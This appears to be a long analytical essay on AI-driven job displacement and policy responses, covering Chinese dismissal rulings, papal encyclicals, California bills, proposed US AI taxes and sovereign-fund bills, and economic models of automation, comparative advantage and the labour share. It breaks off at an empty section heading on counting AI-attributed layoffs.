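In June 2026, an editorial in *Workers' Daily*, China's official trade union newspaper, called for a "dam" to protect workers' rights (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). It urged regulators to supervise algorithms more closely and not to let the market decide on automation whose only purpose is to cut jobs. Stanciuc also cites a Citigroup estimate that AI could displace 70 million Chinese workers.

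Chinese tribunals have ruled against some employers who replaced staff with AI. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had replaced a map-data collector with automated collection. The arbitrators held that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's business decision, not a change in objective circumstances.

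The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court reached a similar result in a case publicised in 2026. A technology company employed a man whose work AI could do. It tried to move him to a job that paid 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal unlawful.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace workers but do not forbid it. Compensation for an unlawful dismissal is normally twice the usual severance, or about two months' pay for each year of service. The same law has a separate procedure for collective layoffs of at least twenty people or a tenth of the staff. An employer may use this procedure after a major technological change if it has altered contracts and still needs to cut jobs. A company that replaces a whole department may therefore have a stronger legal case than one that replaces a single person.

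### The two encyclicals

Religious leaders have also treated the terms of work as a moral and political choice. In his 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII rejected the idea that a wage is fair just because a worker has agreed to it. He wrote that wages should be enough to support a thrifty worker, defended workers' associations, and opposed putting children in workshops before their bodies and minds had developed. He expected the state to step in where workers could not protect themselves.

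Leo XIII also assumed that employers and workers depend on each other, writing that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital." Cheap enough AI would make the first half false. His argument for a fair wage would still hold, because it rests on what a person needs to live, but it would apply to fewer employers.

Pope Leo XIV linked his name to *Rerum Novarum* in May 2025, when he told the cardinals that AI had brought another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Protecting the person suits an economy with little employment better than a duty between master and worker does, because it still covers people who lose their jobs. The encyclical leaves governments to decide who should pay for this. *Rerum Novarum* proposed one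 protection besides wages: the law should help as many people as possible to own property.

### At a firm with 1,000 employees, ten or none

The number of employees changes what each of these measures can do.

| Measure | 1,000 employees | 10 employees | No employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check on dismissals (SB 947) | Covers all of them | Covers all of them | Protects nobody |
| Notice of AI layoffs (SB 951) | Applies to a layoff of 50 or more at a large enough site | Normally does not apply | Does not apply |
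| Limits on surveillance | Protect staff | Protect staff | Protect nobody |
| Union agreement | Protects staff if the firm has signed one | The same, but fewer small firms have one | Matters only if it requires a minimum crew |
| 32-hour week at full pay | Could save 200 jobs if AI does a fifth of the work | Could save two jobs | Has no effect |
| Portable benefits from a levy on wages | Firm pays a large sum | Firm pays a small sum | Firm pays nothing |
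| Chinese rules on dismissal | Make replacement dearer | Make replacement dearer | Have no effect |
| Duty to provide a human | Some people must stay | Some people must stay | Firm must hire or contract with someone |

Most of the rules protect people in jobs, so they weaken as firms cut staff. A large employer can also shrink without triggering them. Under SB 951, a firm with 1,000 employees at one site could lay off 49 people every 31 days, more than 500 in a year, without meeting the definition of a mass layoff. It could also stop hiring. If 15 per cent of the staff left each year and the firm replaced none of them, it would have about 520 employees after four years without having dismissed anyone. An earlier version of SB 951 would have revealed this by requiring firms to give notice when they ended hiring, but legislators removed that requirement.

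The early version of the bill could also have reached much smaller firms. At a firm with ten employees, three layoffs would have met the bill's one-quarter threshold, unless its definition of an employer excluded firms that small.

The duty to provide a human works differently because it requires that a job exist, so a clinic cannot comply by dismissing its last doctor. This is the only kind of rule in the table that still binds a company with no staff, although the company can meet it by paying an outside contractor. Like J. M. Cobbett's 1853 attempt to stop the mills' engines at night, it limits what a business may do with its machines even when nobody works there.

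Such rules can last a long time. New Jersey has barred drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, so petrol stations there still employ attendants. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. These laws survived long after the pumps had become easy to use because enough voters and legislators wanted them.

These protections may save few jobs, however. Suppose a company serves a million customers with AI and 200 of them ask for a person each day. If each call takes six minutes, the company needs twenty hours of human work a day, or about three people. A hospital could likewise have one doctor approve decisions that ten doctors used to make. The law could set a minimum number of staff, as the writers' agreement did, but customers or taxpayers would pay for people the employer would not otherwise hire. That is easier to defend for a nurse or teacher, whose presence patients and pupils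 may value, than for someone who repeats what a machine has already done.

### Cost and competition from unregulated firms

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes SB 947 as adding significant obligations to existing regulations. The economic objection is that rules meant to protect workers can make replacing them more attractive. In the earlier example, a worker who produces 100 a day competes with a machine that costs 40. If a new rule adds 3 a day to the cost of employing that worker, the highest wage the employer will pay falls from 40 to 37.

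A payment due on dismissal may well lead an employer to delay replacing a worker instead. If the worker earns 60 a day, the same machine saves the employer 20 a day, so a dismissal payment of 6,000 would take 300 working days to recover. But an employer who expects a machine to be ready next year may avoid the payment by not hiring anyone. In a 1990 study of mostly rich countries, the economist Edward Lazear found lower employment where the law required more severance pay. John Addison and colleagues later questioned the result after correcting errors in the data.

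Supporters reply that the Californian rules cost little. SB 947 requires a human reviewer only when an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and employers planning a mass layoff already had to send a notice. Supporters also point to harm that the employer does not pay for, such as a wrongful dismissal that costs someone a home. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management had until now had "no rules of the road". These are good arguments for rules that cost little, but a 32-hour week at full pay costs much more, and its supporters have to show that output per hour will rise enough to cover it.

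Competition makes the cost harder to bear, because a rival in Texas or India that can replace its workers can charge less than a Californian firm that must keep them. A national standard, which Goldfarb would like to see, would remove the Texan rival's advantage, and an international one could remove the Indian rival's. A government can also base the duty on where the customer receives the service. A hospital cannot move its patients to Texas to avoid a Californian rule on clinical decisions, and a state could require every company that sells to its residents to provide human customer service.

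The rival may also be a new company in the same city that has never employed anyone. It would follow every rule on dismissal, hours and layoffs at no cost, while an older competitor with 1,000 employees paid for all of them. Extending those rules to every employer would not remove this advantage, because the new company is not an employer. To make it contribute, the law would have to base a charge on something other than employment, such as its sales, profits or computing power.

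## The view that employers' duties should become taxes and shared ownership

Supporters of this view argue that reform should stop relying on employers once there are few employees. The public would provide what employers provide now, and businesses would pay for it through taxes or by giving up shares. Germany's accident insurance of 1884 partly did this, because injured workers claimed on a common fund instead of their own employer, but the money still came from businesses that had workers.

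### A public substitute for each duty

Employers now provide wages, training, accident cover, and contributions to pensions and health insurance. In 2026 US Representative Greg Casar and Senators Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders each put forward a bill to create public substitutes for parts of this.

| What employers provide | Public substitute | Possible source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Public jobs (Casar), higher unemployment benefits (Kelly and Wyden), dividends from a public fund (Sanders) | Taxes on AI companies, or shares in them |
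| Pension and health contributions | State pensions and health care that do not depend on a job | Taxes on consumption or capital |
| Accident cover | No-fault cover for everyone, as in New Zealand | General taxes and levies on risky activities |
| Training | Public training grants, and pay while retraining | Taxes on AI companies or data centres |

The American bills concentrate on income and training, so the best model for accident cover is New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974. It covers injuries at work, at home and on the road, and people without jobs can claim. Employers, earners and vehicle owners pay levies, and general taxes fund cover for people who do not earn. If payrolls shrank, the state would have to replace the employers' levies, but an injured person's claim would stay the same.

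Pensions and health care cost far more, and in many countries they depend on payroll contributions, which are taxes on wages. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University's policy centre, reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. American law taxes capital more lightly, so if income shifted from wages to capital, the economy could grow while tax revenue shrank.

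The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have worked out how far this could go. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, restate their formula for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income. If *h* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises, the limit is

*h* / (1 + *εh*).

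With *ε* at 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent of national income when the labour share is 60 per cent, and 18 per cent when the labour share is 20 per cent. No government taxes work as heavily as the formula allows, but with a labour share of 20 per cent, a government that spends 40 per cent of national income could not raise it all from wages at any tax rate.

In Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving the tax burden off labour. They would rely mostly on consumption taxes while people remain the main consumers. Their working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*, warns that this base could erode too if AI systems come to use most of what the economy produces. A government might then have to tax the resources those systems accumulate. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no say in the work.

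### Taxing the use of AI

Ramzanali groups the 34 taxes by who would pay. Ten are on data centres and cloud computing, two on chips, three on data, and ten on AI companies and their products. Only four are on employers that automate. The other five are changes to general taxes, such as a value-added tax or a higher tax on capital gains.

A token tax is a tax on the units of text or data that an AI system processes. Irwin and colleagues would add it to the bill at the point of sale. At 10 per cent, an AI company that charged a customer $1,000 for tokens would owe the government $100. Cloud-computing firms would check the token counts, since they already record how much computing each AI company uses. If a firm could not verify the count from outside, it would apply an average rate for that kind of model. As a last resort, it would inspect the system.

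Some critics doubt that a government can define what it is taxing. An expert in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asked what counts as one robot, or as one token when software can divide and rearrange things without limit. The same sentence does produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different families of models. It is simpler to tax what customers pay for tokens, which AI companies already record for billing, as Casar pointed out in The American Prospect.

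A tax on AI revenue avoids counting tokens. It also reaches companies that have large sales but no profits. Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. But a revenue tax ignores costs. A company with sales of 100 and costs of 99 would owe 3 under a 3 per cent tax, which would turn its profit of 1 into a loss of 2. Neither a token tax nor a revenue tax easily reaches a business that runs a free model on its own computers, since it buys no tokens and sells no AI.

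An AI company that owes a token tax may pass the cost on to its customers. Suppose an AI agent costs an employer 40 a day and a worker costs 43. If the AI company passes on a 10 per cent tax in full, the agent's price rises to 44 and the employer keeps the worker. If the AI company absorbs the tax to keep its customer, the price stays at 40, the worker loses the job, and the company's owners lose 4 a day. The tax therefore protects jobs only to the extent that customers, including hospitals and small firms, pay it, and whatever they pay does not come from AI's owners. Irwin and colleagues list how the cost would be split between customers and owners as a question for further research.

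Other opponents worry about growth. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that supporters of a tax on computing power overlook its economic costs. Korinek and Lockwood share part of this concern and would tax AI services sold to consumers rather than AI that businesses use for production. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same rule. This rule protects investment but exempts most of the AI that replaces workers. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription, while a retailer that replaced its customer-service staff with AI agents would pay none. A value-added tax would at least apply to what the retailer sells, whether people or machines did the work.

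Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where customers use it, so an AI company could not easily escape the tax by moving abroad. This would also give poorer countries some revenue from AI that runs on computers elsewhere. A foreign company could still use untaxed AI to write software or process claims and then sell the finished product to Americans, so a government would have to tax the import as well.

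### Taxing the replacement of workers

An automation tax is a charge for replacing people with machines, levied, for example, on each layoff or each task that a machine takes over. Irwin and colleagues rate such taxes as hard to audit. An insurer that dismisses 400 clerks and installs AI agents has clearly replaced them, but a rival that opens with no clerks has replaced nobody. To tax the rival equally, officials would have to estimate how many clerks an insurer of its size would once have needed, and that estimate would become harder to defend every year.

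If a government taxes labour and capital equally, it does not have to decide when a machine has replaced a worker. An employer pays payroll contributions on a wage but not on a machine, and American law also lets companies deduct the cost of much new equipment at once. If contributions add 8 to a wage of 100, a machine that costs 104 becomes cheaper than the worker, although the worker was cheaper before tax. Bill Gates, quoted in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov 2026), complains that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". A government can remove the bias by taxing machines more or wages less. Cutting contributions does not penalise any technology, but the government then has to find the money for pensions elsewhere. Neither change would protect the worker's job if the machine cost 40, because the machine would still be much cheaper.

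In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu opposes special AI taxes but supports a shift towards consumption taxes and better tax treatment of worker training. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that he did not expect AI to displace workers too quickly for the country to cope, and that he saw no reason why AI would stop governments from taxing income and consumption. This is a good argument if the aim is only to raise money, but a tax on all consumption does nothing to slow the replacement of workers.

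### The AI Layoff Trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that business owners themselves could gain from an automation tax. Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, but when that worker spends less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

In their model, *N* identical firms sell in one market. Each starts with *L* workers, and one worker does one task. A worker costs *w* and AI costs *c* for the same task, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income in this market. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of their pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

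*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

from spending on the firms' goods. The firms share the market equally, so each bears *ℓ*/*N* of that loss. If a firm automates a fraction *α* of its tasks and the average across all firms is *ᾱ*, its profit is

*π* = Π₀ + *L*(*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − ½*kα*²).

Π₀ is the profit when nobody automates. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises because firms automate the easiest tasks first.

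Suppose seven firms each employ 1,000 people at 100 a day, and AI can do each job for 30, saving 70. Workers spend half their income on these firms' goods and recover 30 per cent of any pay they lose. Each automated job therefore reduces spending by 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, of which the firm that automates loses 5 and its six rivals lose 30. With *k* set at 100, the cost of fitting AI to one more task rises from zero to 100 as a firm automates all its tasks. These proportions follow illustrations in the paper and are not measurements.

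A firm acting alone automates until the next task would cost more to convert than it gains:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = (70 − 5)/100 = 65 per cent.

If all seven decided together, they would count the whole loss:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* = (70 − 35)/100 = 35 per cent.

When all the firms stay at 35 per cent, each earns 6,125 a day more than it would without automation. When they all go to 65 per cent, each gains only 1,625, because its customers have less to spend. Yet a single firm earns more at 65 per cent whatever the others do. It gains 10,625 if it alone goes to 65, and loses 2,875 if it alone stays at 35. Workers are also worse off when all the firms go to 65 per cent. Each firm's original workforce then has an income of 54,500 a day, including replacement income, compared with 75,500 when all the firms stay at 35.

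Promises between the firms would not solve this, since each firm gains by breaking them. More competition makes it worse, because a firm with many rivals bears less of the loss it causes. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at 35 per cent.

The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on rivals:

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) = 35 × 6/7 = 30.

The saving on each task falls from 70 to 40, and a firm acting alone then stops at 35 per cent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers recovered more of their pay, both *ℓ* and the tax the model requires would shrink.

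The other policies do less to slow automation. A basic income gives people money to spend whatever firms do, so it does not change which choice earns a firm the most. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares helps slightly, because part of each firm's profit returns to the market as spending. But even if the seven firms paid all their profits to workers, each would still automate about 61 per cent of its tasks. In this model, public dividends can support people who lose their jobs but cannot replace a tax on automation.

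The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they quickly find jobs at the same pay, *η* is 1, no spending is lost and no tax is needed. If they find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little and the model implies a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers will more likely recover only part of their earnings, because past studies found large and lasting losses after layoffs. They also acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough people for economists to detect the effect, which would show up as falling profits during mass layoffs.

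Several simplifications make the case for the tax look stronger than it may be:

- The basic model ignores what owners spend in the market. If they spent half their profits there, automation would fall from 65 to about 61 per cent, so the gap would narrow but not close.
- Money that owners spend or invest in other industries disappears from the model, although it would create demand and perhaps jobs there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in other industries would also reduce spending in this one.
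- The firms always sell everything they make, so weaker spending lowers prices rather than output. Customers who still have an income gain from that, but the model counts only profits and workers' income in money.
- The model has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls.

Drago and Laine expect the owners of machines to trade with one another, in which case firms may stop depending on workers' spending. In the model, *λ* would then be close to zero, and owners would have no reason of their own to want the tax. A government that cared about workers might still want it.

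The tax also works only if firms cannot avoid it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax in one country alone could push automation abroad, and they suggest an international agreement or a border charge like those used in climate policy.

### Taking shares instead of money

A government can also take a stake in the companies. Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill from June 2026, treats AI as a public resource because its value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and research. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the government half of each company. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing. The bill had no co-sponsors in late September.

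According to a New York Times column in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, Sanders took up the idea after reading an article by two law professors and modelled the fund on Alaska's, which pays out oil income. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, the professors, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner.

Payment in shares suits companies that are valuable but make no profit. If a company with 100 million shares issued 100 million more to the public fund, it would need no cash, and the existing owners would bear the cost as their stake fell from 100% to 50%. Unlike a cash payment, the fund's shares would grow in value with the company. However, investors might put less money into new AI companies if they expected Congress to repeat a tax it had called one-time.

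Dividends would replace wages only if the fund became enormous. A stake worth $1 trillion that paid out 4 per cent a year would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $118. Paying each of them $10,000 a year at that rate would take a fund of $85 trillion. A fund could pay that much only if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income, which is also when people would most need the money. Until then, the same sum can do more as unemployment benefits because they go only to people who have lost work.

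### The Casar, Kelly and Wyden bills

Rep. Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 6 August. According to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would be taxed on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever produces the higher tax. Osmonbekov reports that the rates start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and rise with unemployment. At the starting rates, a company with $1 billion of AI revenue would owe $30 million, unless the value of its tokens exceeded $1.5 billion. The bill uses two measures to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

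If a company used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to cut workforce costs, it would pay the tax itself. That extends the tax to businesses that buy no tokens, but it brings back the problem of proving that AI replaced someone.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, these would be full-time jobs with paid family leave and health cover comparable to what federal employees get. The bill would thus use a tax on machines to create new employers, and the people they hired would again have an employer with duties to them.

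The programme would be small at the starting rates. If AI companies had $200 billion of taxable sales, a 3 per cent tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Supporters see this as an advantage. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, the case for taxing AI sales rather than corporate profits is that sales would grow along with unemployment. However, the rate depends on unemployment from any cause, so a banking crisis that put people out of work would also raise the tax on AI.

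Casar also expects the tax to slow job losses, but the starting rates are too low for that. In the seven-firm example, the right tax was 30 on AI that cost 30. A 3 per cent tax would add 0.90 and reduce automation from 65 to 64.1 per cent of tasks.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. The bill would create an AI Horizon Fund, which *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes as a dedicated federal trust fund. Roll Call reports that the largest technology companies would pay three new taxes, on digital advertising revenue, on AI use and on AI firms' "excess profits". Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which it would later repay. The fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of previous wages for 26 weeks and pay for routes into jobs that rely on human judgment, trust or physical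 presence. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

Wyden published the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) on 23 October, with Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. The bill would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit, starting no later than 2028. The weekly benefit would be at least 75 per cent of a person's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state with an average wage of $1,200 a week, the maximum could be $800. Someone there who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750, while someone who had earned $2,000 might get only $800, or 40 per cent of their earnings.

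*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) adds that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes "transition wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI, and a jobseeker's allowance that would include gig workers. A separate draft would tax data-centre operators to help pay for such support and end some of their tax breaks. Another Senate bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), would also raise money from AI infrastructure instead of AI use. Both approaches are easier to administer than a token tax because data centres are hard to hide, but a company can avoid the charges by building its next data centre abroad.

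None of these bills has become law. Casar's went to two House committees. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that Wyden had introduced his, but the Finance Committee called it draft legislation, and the published text has a blank where the bill number should be. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Even if Wyden's bill passed, benefits that end after a year would not replace wages for people whose skills had lost their value. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the American system exists to cover temporary losses of income, not lasting changes in the labour market.

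In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to "which tax?" before lawmakers had decided what they wanted to achieve. The bills support this complaint. Casar wants one tax both to slow layoffs and to pay for jobs, but the more layoffs it prevents, the less it raises. An employer who keeps a worker to avoid a tax of 50 on the machine pays no tax. A government that mainly wants revenue should choose a low rate on something businesses will keep buying, while one that wants to slow the replacement of workers needs a high rate and should not count on the money.

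### Depending on the government

People who live on public money depend on the government instead of an employer. A worker whose employer withholds wages can sue, strike or find another job, while a citizen whose dividend shrinks can vote but would have to leave the country to live under a different government. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* notes that Sanders's fund would pay Americans directly or "in such manner as Congress may provide". A later Congress could therefore spend the money on something else.

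Legislators can make such a change harder. Kelly's trust fund would keep the money apart from the general budget, and Casar's tax rate would rise without a new vote. A government could go further and give each citizen shares in their own name, because confiscating shares is harder than stopping a payment. But people can sell shares. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of valuable companies.

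Irwin and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, have a deeper worry that AI could turn governments into rentier states. Such states live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing their people's work. Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison with oil producers by describing most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. They want governments to pass a token tax before the incentive to look after citizens disappears. But the more the tax raised, the less the government would need its citizens' work.

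The choice of tax affects whom a government depends on. A government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies has to keep those companies content, while one that relies on a value-added tax loses revenue if it lets its residents become poor, because they buy less.

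## The view that businesses will go on needing people

Public income and shared ownership matter most if paid work shrinks, but many economists and technology advocates doubt that it will. They expect machines to change the work people do, as happened in the nineteenth century, without making people unnecessary. If they are right, existing labour law needs updating but can keep its form.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

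People who fear AI often point to Britain between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker grew almost four times as much as wages, according to the figures Frey uses. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (December 2025) disputes this history. It responds to a newspaper column in which James Pethokoukis, usually an optimist about technology, worried that AI might bring a similar delay before workers benefited.

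ITIF argues that there was little extra output for owners to keep. It puts the growth of output per worker below 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, rising to about 0.8 per cent by 1860, because steam engines still had few industrial uses. Britain was also paying off the debts of the Napoleonic Wars, and a run of poor harvests held down living standards. ITIF cites research finding that labour's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870. It adds that mill owners could not keep the savings from a new machine for long, since rivals bought the same machine and everyone had to cut prices.

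These figures narrow the gap between output and wages but do not close it. At 0.4 per cent a year, output per worker grows by about 27 per cent in sixty years, well below Frey's 46 per cent. If wages rose by 12 per cent over a similar period, the labour share still fell by about an eighth. The research on the labour share covers only the years from 1820, so it leaves out most of the period in dispute.

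ITIF's point about competition is sound, but it shows that customers gain from machines, and workers share in that gain only while they have an income. Cheaper cloth was little help to a handloom weaver who had lost the trade and found no other work. Most children of displaced workers did find other work, because the machines of the time left so much for people to do. Whether AI will leave as much is more an economic question than a historical one.

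### Tasks that AI does not do

A machine usually takes over only part of a job. Suppose an accountant needs eight hours to prepare a small company's accounts, and AI can do six hours of that work. The accountant can now prepare four sets in the time one used to take. If lower fees lead customers to order four times as many sets, the profession needs as many accountants as before, but if orders only double, it needs half as many. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) likewise note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how strongly demand responds.

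The two hours of work that AI cannot do may even become more valuable, because they now limit how quickly each set of accounts can be finished. This lasts only until AI can do that work too.

People also want some things from other people. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet audiences still follow human tournaments. Machines cannot replace the players, because people pay to watch humans play. But millions of spectators support only a few hundred professionals, so such work cannot employ everyone.

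Care and teaching employ far more people, but the preference for a human in those jobs may be weaker than it looks. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would insist on a person. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

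Whether businesses will go on needing people depends partly on the price of machines. A patient who is willing to pay $30 more a session for a human therapist than for an equally good machine will pay up to $90 if the machine costs $60, but only $35 if it costs $5. The therapist can therefore charge up to a fixed amount more than the machine costs.

### Comparative advantage when AI is better at everything

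Some economists argue that people would still have work even if AI did every task better. They cite comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even when its partner produces everything more efficiently. The gains depend on how much of one thing each producer gives up to make another.

Suppose a company runs laboratory analyses and answers customers' letters. In a day, one server or one person can do either of the following:

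| | Analyses | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 100 | 200 |
| One person | 1 | 20 |

A hypothetical company has one server and ten employees, and receives 200 letters a day. The server produces analyses a hundred times as fast as an employee and answers letters ten times as fast. If the server answers the letters, it has no time for anything else, and the employees produce ten analyses a day. If the employees answer the letters, the server produces 100. The company therefore gets ten times as many analyses by giving its employees the work in which the server's advantage is smaller.

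This works because computing power is scarce. In the time the server takes to write a letter, it could do half an analysis, while an employee could do only a twentieth of one in the time they take to write a letter. If the company could get a second server for almost nothing, it would use that server for the letters, and having employees write them would save it very little.

The same numbers set a limit on pay. An employee who writes 20 letters saves a tenth of the server's day. If a server costs $1,000 a day to rent, the company saves $100 and will not pay the employee more than that. This $100 is the cost of replacing the employee with computing power, and it limits what workers can win by striking.

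If the rent for a server then falls to $100 a day, the employee still has a comparative advantage in letters and still has a job, but the limit on the wage falls to $10. If competition makes firms pass on the saving, an analysis that used to sell for $10 sells for $1, so the smaller wage buys as many analyses as before, though it may not buy as much housing. Someone who pays $40 a day for food and a room could live on $100 a day but not on $10, unless those prices also fall. They might not, because data centres compete for land and energy.

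The wage can also fall while servers stay expensive. If AI becomes ten times better at writing letters but no better at anything else, one server can write 2,000 letters a day. The employee's 20 letters then save only a hundredth of the server's day. That time is worth $10, or one analysis, and the employee could produce at least as much by doing analyses.

So people can keep their jobs and still lose most of their pay. Labour law would still apply to them, since they would be employees with hours, managers and a workplace, but a minimum wage would be harder to sustain. A legal minimum of $80 a day does no harm when the company can afford $100, but if the company can afford only $10, the minimum gives it a reason to use the server instead.

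### Restrepo's result on the labour share

Restrepo, who has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025, works out where this leads in the long run. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, which might include hospitality, crafts and customer support, can stay at the same level while the economy grows. In his model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

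If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*).

*Q* is the economy's computing power, and *H* is the computing power that it would take to replicate everything people do. *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. People receive the value of the computing power they save, so total wages are *AH* and the labour share is

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 100 units. If the economy's computers also supply 100 units, people receive half of all income. If computers supply 900 units, people's share falls to 10 per cent, and at 9,900 units it falls to 1 per cent. Total wages are the same in all three cases, and the labour share approaches zero because output grows.

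Ricardo's argument does not prevent this. If the company with ten employees grew to a hundred servers and its mail grew too, ten people could not answer it all. Servers would have to write most of the letters, and the cost of using the servers would determine what each letter was worth. Supplementary work does not prevent it either. Where people still do all of that work, they must earn less than the computing power to do it would cost, because otherwise businesses would automate it.

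Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before such AI arrived. If they were, a group of workers could withdraw from the AI economy, produce things the old way and earn what they used to. However, this applies to the sum of all wages, so people with particular skills could still lose heavily. The argument also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A group that withdrew would need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo thinks such losses would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

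The effect on workers also depends on what limits automation. If the main constraint is computing power, businesses automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly, and they always do when AI masters the last task that a group of workers can do.

Restrepo's rough figures suggest that this end point is some way off. He uses a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. The comparison may mislead, because companies have built many more chips since 2023 and an AI system may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

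Restrepo concludes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the economy he describes, nobody would notice much difference. His model therefore gives little support to the idea that continued employment would preserve workers' bargaining power.

### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

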